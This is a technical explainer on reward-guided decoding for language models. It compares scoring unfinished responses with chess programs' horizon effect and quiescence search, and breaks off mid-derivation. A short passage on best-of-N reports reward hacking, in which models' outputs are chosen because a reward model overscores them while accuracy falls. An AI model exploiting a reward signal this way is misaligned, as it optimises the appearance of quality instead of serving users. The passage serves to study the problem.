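# When evaluating partial generations misleads reward-guided decoding

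## What is reward-guided decoding, and why does it score unfinished text?

Reward-guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model while it generates text, without changing the model itself. A second model, the reward model, scores several possible continuations, and the procedure favours those with high scores. Developers use it to make answers more helpful or less harmful, to find correct solutions in mathematics and, more recently, to choose a software agent's next action. Most reward models are trained on finished responses, but guided decoding applies them to responses that have only begun. A beginning that scores well can still lead to a bad ending. The same problem arose in chess programs when they evaluated positions in the middle of an exchange of pieces, where counting the material one move too early gives the wrong answer.

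### Language models and reward models

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of words. In *Lecture 1* of a course on training such models, Lambert describes the basic loop, in which the model predicts the next token from the tokens so far and repeats. Let x be the prompt, y the response, and the prefix the part of the response written so far. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given x and the prefix. A decoding rule then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one drawn according to the probabilities (sampling). The chosen token is added to the prefix, and the loop never revises it.

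A reward model turns a prompt and a response into a single number, r(x, y). The training data usually consist of pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. The standard way to get scores out of such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B at

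P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded preferences are as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

averaged over all pairs, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Two details in Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, matter for what follows. Only differences between scores count, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the preference probabilities as they were. And the usual design reads the score off at the last token of the response.

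A reward model trained to give one score to a finished response is an outcome reward model in the broad sense. Lambert notes that the term has several meanings, and a narrower one covers models that learn from right and wrong final answers and output a probability of correctness at every token. A process reward model learns from labels on the intermediate steps of a response, typically the lines of a mathematical solution, and gives a score at the end of each step. Its training therefore includes prefixes, but the labels usually record whether a step is correct, not whether the solution is likely to reach the right answer.

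### The distribution that guidance aims at

The goal of guidance has a precise form. Suppose one wants responses with high reward that still resemble the output of the base model, the unchanged language model that proposes the text. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, express this as maximising the expected reward minus a penalty, 1/β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the base model's. The solution is

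π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Each response's base probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. At β = 0, this gives the base model's distribution. At β = 1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of one response relative to another by e, about 2.7, and a larger β favors high-reward responses more strongly. Some papers divide the reward by β instead, so a small β means strong guidance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat models on preferences, aims for the same distribution by changing the model's weights.

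The obstacle is computing Z(x), the sum of that product over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^576 possible responses of 128 tokens, and the reward model would have to score them all. Generating one token at a time has the same problem, because the exact probability of the next token under π* depends on the rewards of all the finished responses that token could lead to.

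### One step of token-level guidance

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) takes a shortcut by running the reward model on the prefix itself. One step works as follows.

1. The base model gives its next-token probabilities, and the procedure keeps the k most probable tokens.
2. It appends each of them to the prefix and runs the reward model on each of the k extended prefixes.
3. For each token it adds β times the reward to the log-probability: score(v) = log π_base(v | x, prefix) + β · r(x, prefix + v).
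4. It takes the token with the highest total, or samples one with probability proportional to exp(score).

The normalising sum now runs over k tokens, so it takes almost no compute. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user asks how to fall asleep faster, and the response so far is "Try".

| Next token | Base probability | Log-probability | Reward of extended prefix | Total at β = 0 | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 3 |
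|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taking | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.0 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| keeping | 0.30 | −1.20 | 1.0 | −1.20 | −0.20 | 1.80 |
| reading | 0.10 | −2.30 | 1.6 | −2.30 | −0.70 | 2.50 |

Greedy decoding picks "taking" without guidance, "keeping" at β = 1 and "reading" at β = 3, with the switches at β of about 0.69 and 1.83. Sampling changes more gradually with β, and at β = 1 it picks the three tokens with probabilities of 31, 43 and 26 per cent respectively. The reward of 0.0 is for the unfinished text "Try taking", which could continue with a warm bath or a double dose of sleeping pills.

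Khanov and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. With k = 10 and a weight of 1.5, the average reward was 19.56% higher than under greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated the guided response better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. The higher reward is weaker evidence of improvement because the same reward model guided the text and scored it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still gives the same sum of log-probability and weighted reward as the general form of token-level guidance, and focuses on how to set the trade-off between reward and safety.

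### Segments, beams and whole responses

Token-level guidance needs k reward-model calls for every token, and a single added token gives the reward model little to judge. Many methods therefore let the base model write a segment, such as a sentence or a fixed block of tokens, before scoring it. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) describes a blockwise best-of-N procedure in which the base model samples several candidate segments, the reward model scores the prefix as extended by each, and the highest-scoring segment is kept. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) draws one segment at a time and accepts it if the extended prefix reaches a reward threshold. Otherwise, it accepts the segment with probability exp(β · (reward − threshold)), which falls as the shortfall grows. The threshold rises as the response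 gets longer.

Both of these procedures carry a single prefix forward, whereas reward-guided beam search carries several so that one poor early choice doesn't have to determine the response. In each round, it extends every surviving prefix in several ways, scores all the resulting candidates, and prunes the list. For example, the experiments in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) keep four prefixes and extend each in 4, 8 or 12 ways. A process reward model then ranks the resulting 16 to 48 candidates to select the next four.

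The gains in mathematics can be large. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (Jeong, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B alone solves 60.6% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With a process reward model and eight beams, it solves 76.2%, close to the 80.3% solved by Qwen2.5-32B, which is ten times larger. This comparison makes the small model look somewhat better than it should, because the size difference doesn't count the process reward model, which has 7 billion parameters in the paper's timing experiments.

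In best-of-N, the base model writes N complete responses, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. According to Lambert, related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a query. The other procedures described so far score unfinished text at every step until the response ends, while best-of-N scores only complete responses.

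Reward models can also be unreliable when they score finished responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) finds that drawing more samples can make best-of-N worse through reward hacking, in which responses are selected because the reward model mistakenly scores them too highly. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports this effect on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam. As N grew to 48, the reward of the selected response kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. So when guided decoding fails, scoring too early is not necessarily the cause.

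Lin and Zhang also compared ARGS with best-of-64 using the same base and reward models. On 100 HH-RLHF prompts, the two took about the same time, 212 and 201 minutes. The average helpfulness score from a Gemini judge was 8.03 without guidance, 8.12 with ARGS and 8.67 with best-of-64. With a smaller base model and a weaker reward model, ARGS lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 39.5% to 37.3%, a drop not much bigger than the spread between runs, while best-of-64 raised it to 44.2%. These results suggest that scoring unfinished text does make outputs worse, but they don't isolate its effect, because the methods also differ in other ways.

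### Why people accept early scores

Reward-guided decoding is appealing partly because developers don't have to retrain the language model. As Rashid and colleagues point out, a reward model can be much smaller than the model it steers, and developers can combine reward models or reuse one with any base model. But best-of-N has the same advantage, so this explains why developers use guided decoding in general, not why they score prefixes.

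The first reason to score prefixes is to avoid wasted computation. Best-of-64 generates 64 full responses and discards 63, including those that went wrong in the first sentence. Token-level search avoids this waste, but its reward-model calls use up the computation it saves. Scoring segments is a compromise between the two. In Lin and Zhang's timings, Li and colleagues' accept-or-reject method took 92 minutes on the HH-RLHF prompts, less than half as long as either ARGS or best-of-64.

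Scoring unfinished text also allows early correction. Quamar and colleagues fixed the total number of sampled segments and varied how they were distributed across the response. Sampling most of them at the start (six candidates for the first block, then three, two and one, in their illustration) beat an even split, which in turn beat a schedule that favoured the end. On grade-school mathematics with Mistral-7B, the front-loaded schedule won against the unguided model 77.2% of the time, compared with 53.7% for best-of-30 on the same budget. One of their eight models, Pythia-6.9B, showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. A good choice helps most in the first block, but that is also where the reward model has the least text to evaluate.

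The argument is even stronger for agents, because their steps have effects outside the text. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, observe that an agent working on a user's own computer cannot easily make N full attempts in parallel, because there is only one computer. They had one language model propose four or eight candidate actions at each turn and a second model choose which to execute. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the pass rate of Qwen3.6-35B rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four candidates and 55.2% with eight. The pass rate of the larger K2-Horizon-375B rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four and 76.7% with eight. Attempts took 40 to 50% fewer turns but used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens. The selector was a general-purpose language model more capable than the generator, so some of the gain may come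 from its greater ability. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes similar systems for operating websites, which propose several browser actions and let a ranker or a process reward model choose among them.

### Trained on finished responses, used on prefixes

The same mismatch appears in a coding agent from 2026. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) multiply the probability of each candidate action by exp(β · score), which applies the target formula from above to a single step. This guidance raised the share of issues that their 30-billion-parameter model resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, from 63.5% to 71.2%. The scores come from what they call a process reward model. But they trained it on pairs of complete attempts, using a Bradley-Terry loss, and it rated each attempt only after the end. During guidance, it scores the attempt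 so far plus one proposed action. A model called a "process reward model" may therefore not have been trained on intermediate steps. Quamar and colleagues also use that name for the model in their harmlessness tests, which is a general-purpose reward model fine-tuned on human preference data.

Han and colleagues' gain shows that reward-guided decoding can work despite the mismatch. But when the training pairs are all finished responses, no term in the Bradley-Terry loss contains the score of a prefix, so the network's score for "Try taking" is a by-product of learning to score finished responses. Rashid and colleagues prove that such scores can be arbitrary, and they train a reward model on prefixes instead.

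An early sign of trouble appeared in the ARGS results, where the average reward of finished responses rose and then fell as the weight on the reward increased. Reward hacking of the kind seen in best-of-N would have raised the average, because the same reward model steered and graded the responses. Khanov and colleagues suspected that a heavy weight favours "short-term rewards" at the expense of the response as a whole.

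## What did game-playing programs learn about judging unfinished positions?

A chess program has much the same problem as a reward model that scores a prefix. It has to compare positions in the middle of a game, although the rules give a result only at the end. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) used an average of about 30 legal moves per position, which gives roughly 10^120 ways to play a 40-move game. At a million lines a second, a computer would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Since programs can't play out every line, they look a few moves ahead, stop, and estimate which side is better placed.

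### Static evaluation and minimax

The estimate is a static evaluation, a number that depends only on the current position. Shannon's example adds up White's pieces, with 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts Black's total, so a positive score favours White. It also deducts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. A king counts 200, more than everything else combined, so that the formula also covers checkmate.

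An exact evaluation would need only three values: win, draw and loss. Shannon's formula gives a wider range of values, and Shannon thought it had only "a kind of statistical validity", because a counterexample probably exists for every chess principle. Kaindl (1988) pointed out in *Minimaxing* that no satisfactory theory explained what such numbers mean, and that a single number includes no measure of its own reliability. Programs that used single numbers still played better than programs built on more complicated schemes.

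To choose a move, a program combines static evaluation with minimax, a rule that assumes each side will pick the move that is best for itself. Depth is measured in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. If f(P) is the static score of position P, the value of P after a search of d plies is

V(P, 0) = f(P)

V(P, d) = the maximum of V(P′, d − 1) over all positions P′ that White can move to, if it is White's turn

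V(P, d) = the minimum of V(P′, d − 1) over all positions P′ that Black can move to, if it is Black's turn.

In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. Only the nine final positions receive a static score, and all earlier positions get their values from those scores.

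Searching deeper usually helps a lot. Kaindl cites a 1982 experiment in which Ken Thompson had versions of the chess program Belle play each other at search depths of three to eight plies. Each extra ply added about 250 points to the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. A 250-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 81%. The eight-ply version beat the seven-ply version 16½ to 3½.

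### Stopping in the middle of an exchange

Minimax passes the static scores up the tree as if they were correct, so the result depends heavily on where the search stops. Suppose material is level and the only possible capture is White's queen taking a pawn that another black pawn defends.

| Search stops | Material since the start | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
| before the capture | no change | 0 |
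| after the queen takes the pawn | White has gained 1 | +1 |
| after Black recaptures | White has gained 1 and lost 9 | −8 |

A one-ply search compares +1 for the capture with about 0 for a quiet move, and plays the capture. The +1 is correct for the position right after the capture, but that position lasts only one ply. Shannon had warned that evaluation functions of this type "can only be applied in relatively quiescent positions" (quiet positions, in this reference), and considered it meaningless to use them during a series of exchanges.

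Shannon thought it better to examine the specific moves in an exchange, as human players do, than to add terms to the formula for exchanges in progress. Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and in one experiment a master looked at 44 positions along 16 lines, which ranged in depth from a single move by Black to four and a half moves. A program that searched every line to three moves for each side would need about a billion evaluations per move. At a microsecond each, these would take more than 16 minutes, and the search would still stop in the middle of exchanges.

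Shannon therefore proposed a crude stability test, g(P), which equals 1 if a piece of lower value attacks any piece, if a piece has more attackers than defenders, or if there is a check, and 0 otherwise. The program would follow a line until g(P) reached 0, but always for at least two moves and at most perhaps ten. A separate function would choose which moves to follow, favouring checks, captures and attacks because they leave the opponent few replies. Shannon added that this function should not discard moves just because they look bad at first sight, since a move that offers a piece is often very strong.

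### The horizon effect

*Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) named the horizon effect and traced it to the interaction between static evaluation and the rules for ending a search. The horizon is the point where the search stops. The search misses later events, and because the program chooses moves by the scores at the horizon, it tends to pick moves that push bad events beyond it.

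Suppose Black will win a trapped white bishop whatever White does. The search covers four plies, and the capture comes on the fourth. White can first offer a pawn, creating a threat that Black has to answer by taking the pawn. The offer and the reply delay the bishop's capture to the sixth ply, which the search doesn't reach.

| White's decision | Score if the bishop goes now | Score if White offers a pawn | What happens |
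|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3 | −1 | White gives up a pawn |
| Second | −4 | −2 | White gives up another pawn |
| Third | −5 | no useful offer left | Black takes the bishop |

White loses 5 points of material instead of 3. The program correctly preferred the higher score at each decision, but the scores of −1 and −2 left out a loss that was still coming.

*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) describes the negative horizon effect, in which a program delays a loss until it falls beyond the search depth, then scores the position as if the loss had been avoided. In one example, the program searches three plies and then checks for captures. Black threatens to trap a white bishop by advancing a pawn. The program, playing White, finds a line in which it attacks a black knight with a pawn, Black takes the pawn, and White moves the bishop. The search ends there, and no sequence of captures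 wins the bishop, so the program scores it as safe. But Black can still trap the bishop with the pawn advance, which the capture check leaves out. On the next turn, the program would probably give up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs continue this way for five or six moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind. Guided decoding can postpone a bad outcome in a comparable way, although a response has no opponent.

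The positive horizon effect, by contrast, makes a program take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn close to promotion and can force Black to give up a knight for it by pushing it at once. A three-ply search finds this gain, but White then has to deliver checkmate with a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. Two preparatory bishop moves, which Black could not have prevented, would instead have forced the pawn through to become a queen. The gain would still have been available after those moves, but a three-ply search does not count a queen that arrives later.

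Berliner also classed illusory gains as positive horizon effects. Suppose a program gives a higher score for a white knight on a strong central square, even though Black can drive it away with one reply. If White first exchanges pawns and rooks, the knight reaches the square on the last ply of the search, which raises the score. Black's reply comes one ply later, and White has committed to the exchanges before that reply comes within the search.

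The two effects call for different remedies. Berliner expected the negative effect to disappear if the program applied the same rules to the main search and to the extra search at its end. To avoid taking gains too early, which he didn't blame on the search, the program would need to know that an advantage can wait and look for the best way to use it. Extending the search a little was not enough in either case. Richard Greenblatt's program from the 1960s looked two plies further whenever it found a new best line, which catches a threat that takes one move to carry out but not one that takes two. Nearly twenty years after Berliner's paper, Tony Marsland's survey, as quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki, still described the insertion of delaying moves as "an unresolved defect of chess programs".

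### Quiescence search

Quiescence search puts Shannon's advice into practice. When the main search reaches its limit, the program continues with forcing moves alone, usually captures, and accepts a static score only where the side to move has nothing better to do. Let f(P) now be the static score from the point of view of the side to move. The procedure Q(P) is short:

1. Compute f(P) and keep it as the best score so far. This option is called standing pat.
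2. List the forcing moves. If there are none, return the best score.
3. Make each forcing move in turn, run Q on the new position, and reverse the sign of the result, because the other side is now to move.
4. If a result is higher than the best score so far, replace the best score with it.
5. Return the best score.

As a formula, Q(P) = max(f(P), max over forcing moves m of −Q(P after m)).

A player in check cannot stand pat, because the rules require a response to the check. Programs therefore usually examine every legal reply.

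The procedure handles the queen example as follows, with all scores converted to White's point of view.

| Position | Side to move | Stand pat | Best capture | Q returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the capture | White | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| After the queen takes the pawn | Black | +1 | −8 | −8 |
| After Black recaptures | White | −8 | none | −8 |

If the main search stops just after the queen takes the pawn, Q returns −8 instead of +1 and the program rejects the capture. If the search stops one ply earlier, Q returns 0, because White doesn't have to take the pawn. Without the option to stand pat, the program would score this position at −8. Berliner described essentially the same rule in 1974. The program tries all capture sequences and accepts the result if it improves the position for the side that starts them.

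Restricting the moves keeps the search finite. A game of chess allows at most 30 captures, since kings never leave the board, and most capture sequences end after a few. Checks can go on indefinitely, so a program that includes them needs another limit. Even a capture search takes time that the program could have spent on the main search, where an extra ply brought Belle about 250 Elo points. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) warns that making quiescence search work takes much experimentation, because the right settings depend on the program's static evaluation.

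### Where quiescence search fails

Standing pat assumes that the side to move has at least one move that is no worse than doing nothing. This is usually true, but it fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes things worse and the rules of chess don't allow a pass. In a simple case, each side has one king and one pawn, and each king defends its own pawn and attacks the other. Material is level and neither king can capture, so Q returns a score near 0. But the player to move has to move their king away, loses the pawn, and normally loses the game. Zugzwang occurs mostly in endgames.

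Standing pat is also too optimistic when the opponent threatens two things at once. Kaindl singles out positions in which the side to move has several pieces at risk of capture. The player can move one to safety and may lose another, but the static score still includes them all. Depending on the rest of the position, the player may be able to avoid the loss. For instance, one of two attacked rooks may be able to give check, which gains time to save both.

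Searching only captures causes a separate failure, because it leaves out the pawn move that traps Berliner's bishop, as well as forks (moves that attack two pieces at once) and threats of checkmate. The main search finds these quiet threats only if it is deep enough. Adding more types of moves would catch some of them, but each addition makes the search larger and brings it closer to the full search it was meant to avoid. Choosing what to search is harder for text, because a response has no list of captures to follow.

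Don Beal's generalised quiescence search, published in 1990, uses null moves, in which a side passes its turn, instead of a fixed list of forcing moves. Since moving is normally better than passing, the score after a pass gives a lower limit on what the side to move can achieve. The same test for the opponent gives an upper limit, and the search can stop where the two meet. The method applies to other games besides chess, but it still assumes that moving is better than passing, which is false in zugzwang.

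### Singular extensions

Quiescence search extends a line because of the type of move in it. Singular extensions, which the developers of the chess machine Deep Thought introduced in the late 1980s, instead depend on how the alternative moves score. A move is singular if it scores better than every alternative by a set margin, and the program searches it one ply deeper. Suppose the margin is 1 and the four possible replies to a threat score −0.2, −3.1, −3.4 and −5.0 for the defender. The program extends the −0.2 reply because the score of the whole line depends on it.

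This helps counter delaying moves. If White offers a pawn that Black has to take, the exchange delays the loss of the bishop by two plies, but it also makes Black's reply singular, so the extension restores part of the lost depth. The method can also follow a long chase without captures in which the king has only one safe square each time. The program has to search the alternatives to establish that one move stands out, which takes time. If a slow threat leaves several replies with similar scores, no move qualifies and the search isn't extended.

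### When deeper search makes decisions worse

All these remedies assume that looking further ahead improves the decision. Around 1980, two researchers independently found that it doesn't always. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Pathology*, Beal built a simple mathematical model of minimax and was surprised to find that values passed up from deeper positions were somewhat less reliable than direct static scores. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) describes an infinite class of game trees in which deeper search makes the choice of move increasingly random.

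Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, then found the same behaviour in a playable game that Judea Pearl had invented for other purposes. The board is a grid of random 1s and 0s. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, the opponent does the same horizontally, and they alternate until a single square remains. If it holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. Nau set the probability of a 1 at about 0.382, which keeps the game fair. His static evaluation was the number of 1s left on the board, a sensible measure that becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game.

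With seven or fewer moves left, deeper search tended to improve the chance of a correct decision. In longer games, deeper search increasingly reduced that chance, unless it came within one move of the end. So better evaluations near the end of the game were not enough to make deeper search worthwhile.

Suppose, for example, that White is winning in both positions that Black can move to, and the static evaluation wrongly scores each as a loss for White 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one position looks like a loss 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). Minimax assumes that Black will choose that position, so the minimax value is wrong almost twice as often as a single evaluation. If the errors always occur together, the figure stays at 10%. Other combinations of won and lost positions reduce the error, so the net effect depends on how common each combination is.

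Nau also tested a version with the same rules but with the board filled so that neighbouring positions had similar strength, and the pathology disappeared. Kaindl argued that real chess resembles this version, because pieces move one at a time, so most of the position carries over from one move to the next, and a player with twice the opponent's material usually keeps a large advantage. Pearl had objected that minimax might still amplify errors in chess, with other benefits hiding the damage. Kaindl replied that a full search mostly examines bad moves, which lead to positions so one-sided that one further mistake doesn't change who is winning. Beal had checked endings with a king and pawn against a king, for which a complete database exists, and found that neighbouring positions were similar enough in strength to make search beneficial.

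Later work mostly supports this view of chess, with exceptions. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues, who found that pathology is strongest when there are many possible moves, when nearby positions differ greatly in value, and when the static evaluation has few distinct levels. The pathology was not widespread in real games, but it did occur in some parts of chess. Other researchers have observed it in problems with a single decision-maker, so it doesn't require an opponent.

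### Training evaluators on quiet positions

In the appendix to his 1950 paper, Shannon proposed that the static evaluation should measure advantages that last longer than the lines the program calculates, such as material and pawn structure. The search should handle forks, discovered checks and other immediate tactics. Such an evaluation function has to be accurate only where the search stops. With quiescence search, those positions are mostly quiet, so developers tune the function on quiet positions too. Reward-guided decoding lacks this match between training and use when it scores prefixes with a model trained on finished responses.

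The same reasoning applies to the neural networks that have replaced most handwritten formulas. The common design in current engines is NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". After each move it recalculates only what has changed, which makes it fast enough to evaluate millions of positions during a search. The leading engine, Stockfish, adopted one in August 2020. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained the network on the evaluations that moderate-depth searches gave to millions of positions.

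Noisy positions make this training harder. Just after the queen has captured the pawn, for example, a search gives about −8 if a black pawn can recapture, and about +1 if that pawn stands one square further away. The network has to predict scores nine points apart for nearly identical boards. To do that, it would need to learn to calculate exchanges, which quiescence search already does.

Engine developers have reported that leaving such positions in the training data produces weaker engines. A developer who posts as nkg114mc asked about this in *Why NNUE trainer requires an online qsearch on each training position?*, a January 2022 thread on the forum TalkChess. An older trainer ran quiescence search from every training position and used the quiet position at the end of the line. Tomasz Sobczyk, who worked on Stockfish's newer trainer, replied from memory that training without any filter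 had produced networks about 100 Elo points weaker, a gap that gives the stronger side an expected score of about 64%. The newer trainer skipped positions in which the best move was a capture or the king was in check, which removed 20 to 40% of the data. nkg114mc reported a loss of 60 to 80 points in a different engine with a much simpler, linear evaluation.

It is less clear how exact the filter has to be. Sobczyk's team briefly tried saving the quiet position at the end of each line, but the files became about 15 times larger and a proper test was impractical. In *Tactics in training data*, a 2021 discussion that niel5946 started on the same forum, Jonathan Kreuzer reported a clear but not huge gain from using quiet positions. Connor McMonigle had found that dropping positions in which the engine had played a tactical move was simpler than following the captures to their end, and worked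 better in limited tests. These results are informal and come from different engines, but they all suggest that some filtering helps.

Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, turned the practice into an explicit procedure for Chinese chess. They collected positions from 44,000 grandmaster games and 30,000 games between engines, and tried every legal move from each one to generate more. A resulting position stayed in the training set only if it passed three tests:

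- The king was not in check.
- The static score differed from the quiescence search score by no more than 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn).
- The static score differed from the score of an ordinary minimax search by no more than 70 centipawns.

The comparison with quiescence search removes positions where a piece can be captured without loss. The comparison with minimax also removes positions with quiet threats, such as a knight move that attacks the king and a rook together. Tan and Watkinson Medina report that noisy positions sometimes stopped training from converging and led the engine to sacrifice pieces for no reason, but they give no figures for this. Their network won 65% of its games against the handwritten evaluation they had started from, a gain of about 100 Elo points. They didn't compare it with a network trained on unfiltered positions, so the result shows the benefit of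 the network and the filter together. The developers' informal comparisons are stronger evidence for filtering itself.

Tan and Watkinson Medina also warn against confusing quiet positions with balanced ones. They recommend that at least 40% of the training positions have one side ahead by more than a pawn's worth. They argue that a network trained only on balanced positions could give away two rooks and still score the game as equal.

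## What should the score of an unfinished response mean?

In chess, a static evaluation estimates the result with best play, which is an exact value. An unfinished response has no such value until someone defines one, and the usual training of a reward model doesn't provide a definition. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on finished responses can give unfinished ones any scores and still fit its training data equally well.

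### Why training leaves prefix scores open

We can treat the reward model as a table with one entry for every string of tokens, finished or not. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the entries for finished responses, so replacing all the others with random numbers would not change the loss. A table that minimises the loss would therefore still minimise it after this replacement.

Rashid and colleagues reach the result by dividing the reward among tokens. They write the score of a prefix as the sum of the rewards of its tokens. Training settles the sum for a finished response, but many divisions give the same sum. Take a response of three tokens with a total reward of 4:

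| Rewards of the three tokens | Score after one token | Score after two | Score when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10, −3, −3 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Comparing finished responses cannot distinguish these. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), which deals with assigning credit to single tokens during training, similarly argues that a judgment of the whole response doesn't determine how to divide credit among its tokens, and that a model can infer a division only with further data or prior assumptions. *GenARM* (2024) attributes inaccuracies in ARGS to this problem, since a model that scores whole responses doesn't directly provide the next-token rewards that guidance needs.

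The division 0, 0, 4 is the extreme case. If every prefix scores zero, β times the reward adds nothing to any candidate, so the next-token probabilities are the base model's. Guidance affects only the last token, when the rest of the response is already written.

Even that last effect can be meaningless if responses vary in length. The last token is then the marker that ends the response, and it competes with ordinary tokens whose extended prefixes still score zero. At β = 1, a reward of +2 for the finished response multiplies the odds of stopping by about seven, and a reward of −2 divides them by about seven. But the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards, so subtracting 4 from the reward of every finished response changes +2 to −2 without affecting the fit.

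Unlike a table, a real reward model is a neural network that computes all its scores with the same weights, so what it learns from finished responses also affects how it scores prefixes. The theorem shows that the training loss doesn't control this effect. It doesn't show that prefix scores are random in practice, and the gains from ARGS suggest that they carry some information. One plausible guess is that the network treats a prefix as a response that stops abruptly. It would then score "Try taking" badly because those words are useless on their own, and score a polite, complete first sentence well whatever came after it. This would be like counting material in the middle of an exchange in chess. We would have to measure how well such scores predict the finished result, but first we need to know what a correct score would be.

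### Five candidate definitions

Let s be a prefix, c a continuation that completes it, and s + c the finished response. E is the average over continuations the base model would write. Each definition below turns the possible rewards r(s + c) into one number, V(s).

| Value of a prefix | Definition | Who finishes the response |
|---|---|---|
| Preference frequency | σ(V(s₁) − V(s₂)) = probability that a response beginning with s₁ is preferred to one beginning with s₂ | whoever wrote the preference data |
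| Mean | V(s) = E[r(s + c)] | the base model |
| Maximum | V(s) = highest r(s + c) over all c | a writer who always finds the best ending |
| Minimum | V(s) = lowest r(s + c) over all c | a writer who always finds the worst ending |
| Soft value | V(s) = (1/β) log E[exp(β · r(s + c))] | the base model under guidance of strength β |

The preference frequency comes from the remedy that Rashid and colleagues proposed in 2024. They cut both responses in each training pair short, keep the labels "preferred" and "rejected" for the resulting prefixes, and train a model on them. They argue that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores satisfy the definition in the table.

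Such a value depends on which responses happen to be in the data. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu et al., 2025) shows this with a dataset of three comparisons. The best response beats a mediocre one, which beats two bad ones. The best response and the two bad ones share an opening, so that opening wins only one of three comparisons against the mediocre response's opening. Its score is therefore about 0.69 (log 2) lower, although it is the only opening in the data that leads to the best response.

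In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a separate model to predict the mean, V. At each token, they balance raising this mean, weighted by the guidance strength β, against moving away from the base model's distribution. The best balance is to choose token v with probability proportional to π_base(v | s) · exp(β · V(s + v)). This calculation treats every token as the last one that guidance will influence. The mean is calculated as if the base model wrote the rest alone, but guidance actually continues to the end of the response. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the whole-response objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

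Rashid and colleagues (2025) argue for scoring an unfinished response by the highest reward any of its completions could receive. This is convenient because the value of a prefix equals the highest value among its one-token extensions, so a model can learn it one token at a time. Taken literally, however, this score barely distinguishes one prefix from another, because a response that opens with a wrong answer can correct itself in the next sentence and go on to be excellent.

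The minimum has the same weakness in reverse, because almost any harmless opening could be followed by something terrible. Chess programs compute a minimum over the opponent's replies, and using the minimum makes sense where somebody is actively trying to bring about the worst ending. To be usable, either measure would have to be limited to reasonably likely continuations, for example by taking the worst of 20 rollouts.

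*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the soft value approaches the mean reward as β shrinks to zero and the maximum as β grows. With a negative β, which steers towards low reward, it approaches the minimum as β becomes more negative. For small β, the soft value is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance of the reward, so if two prefixes have the same mean, a small positive β favours the one whose reward varies more.

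### Why the soft value gives the exact target

If we omit the prompt x, the target distribution from the start of this reference is π*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z. The soft value of a prefix combines the rewards of all the finished responses it can lead to into one number. We can show in four steps that this number is enough for exact sampling.

1. The probability that a response drawn from the target begins with s is the sum of π*(s + c) over all continuations c.
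2. Inserting the formula for the target turns this into π_base(s) / Z times the sum over c of π_base(c | s) · exp(β · r(s + c)).
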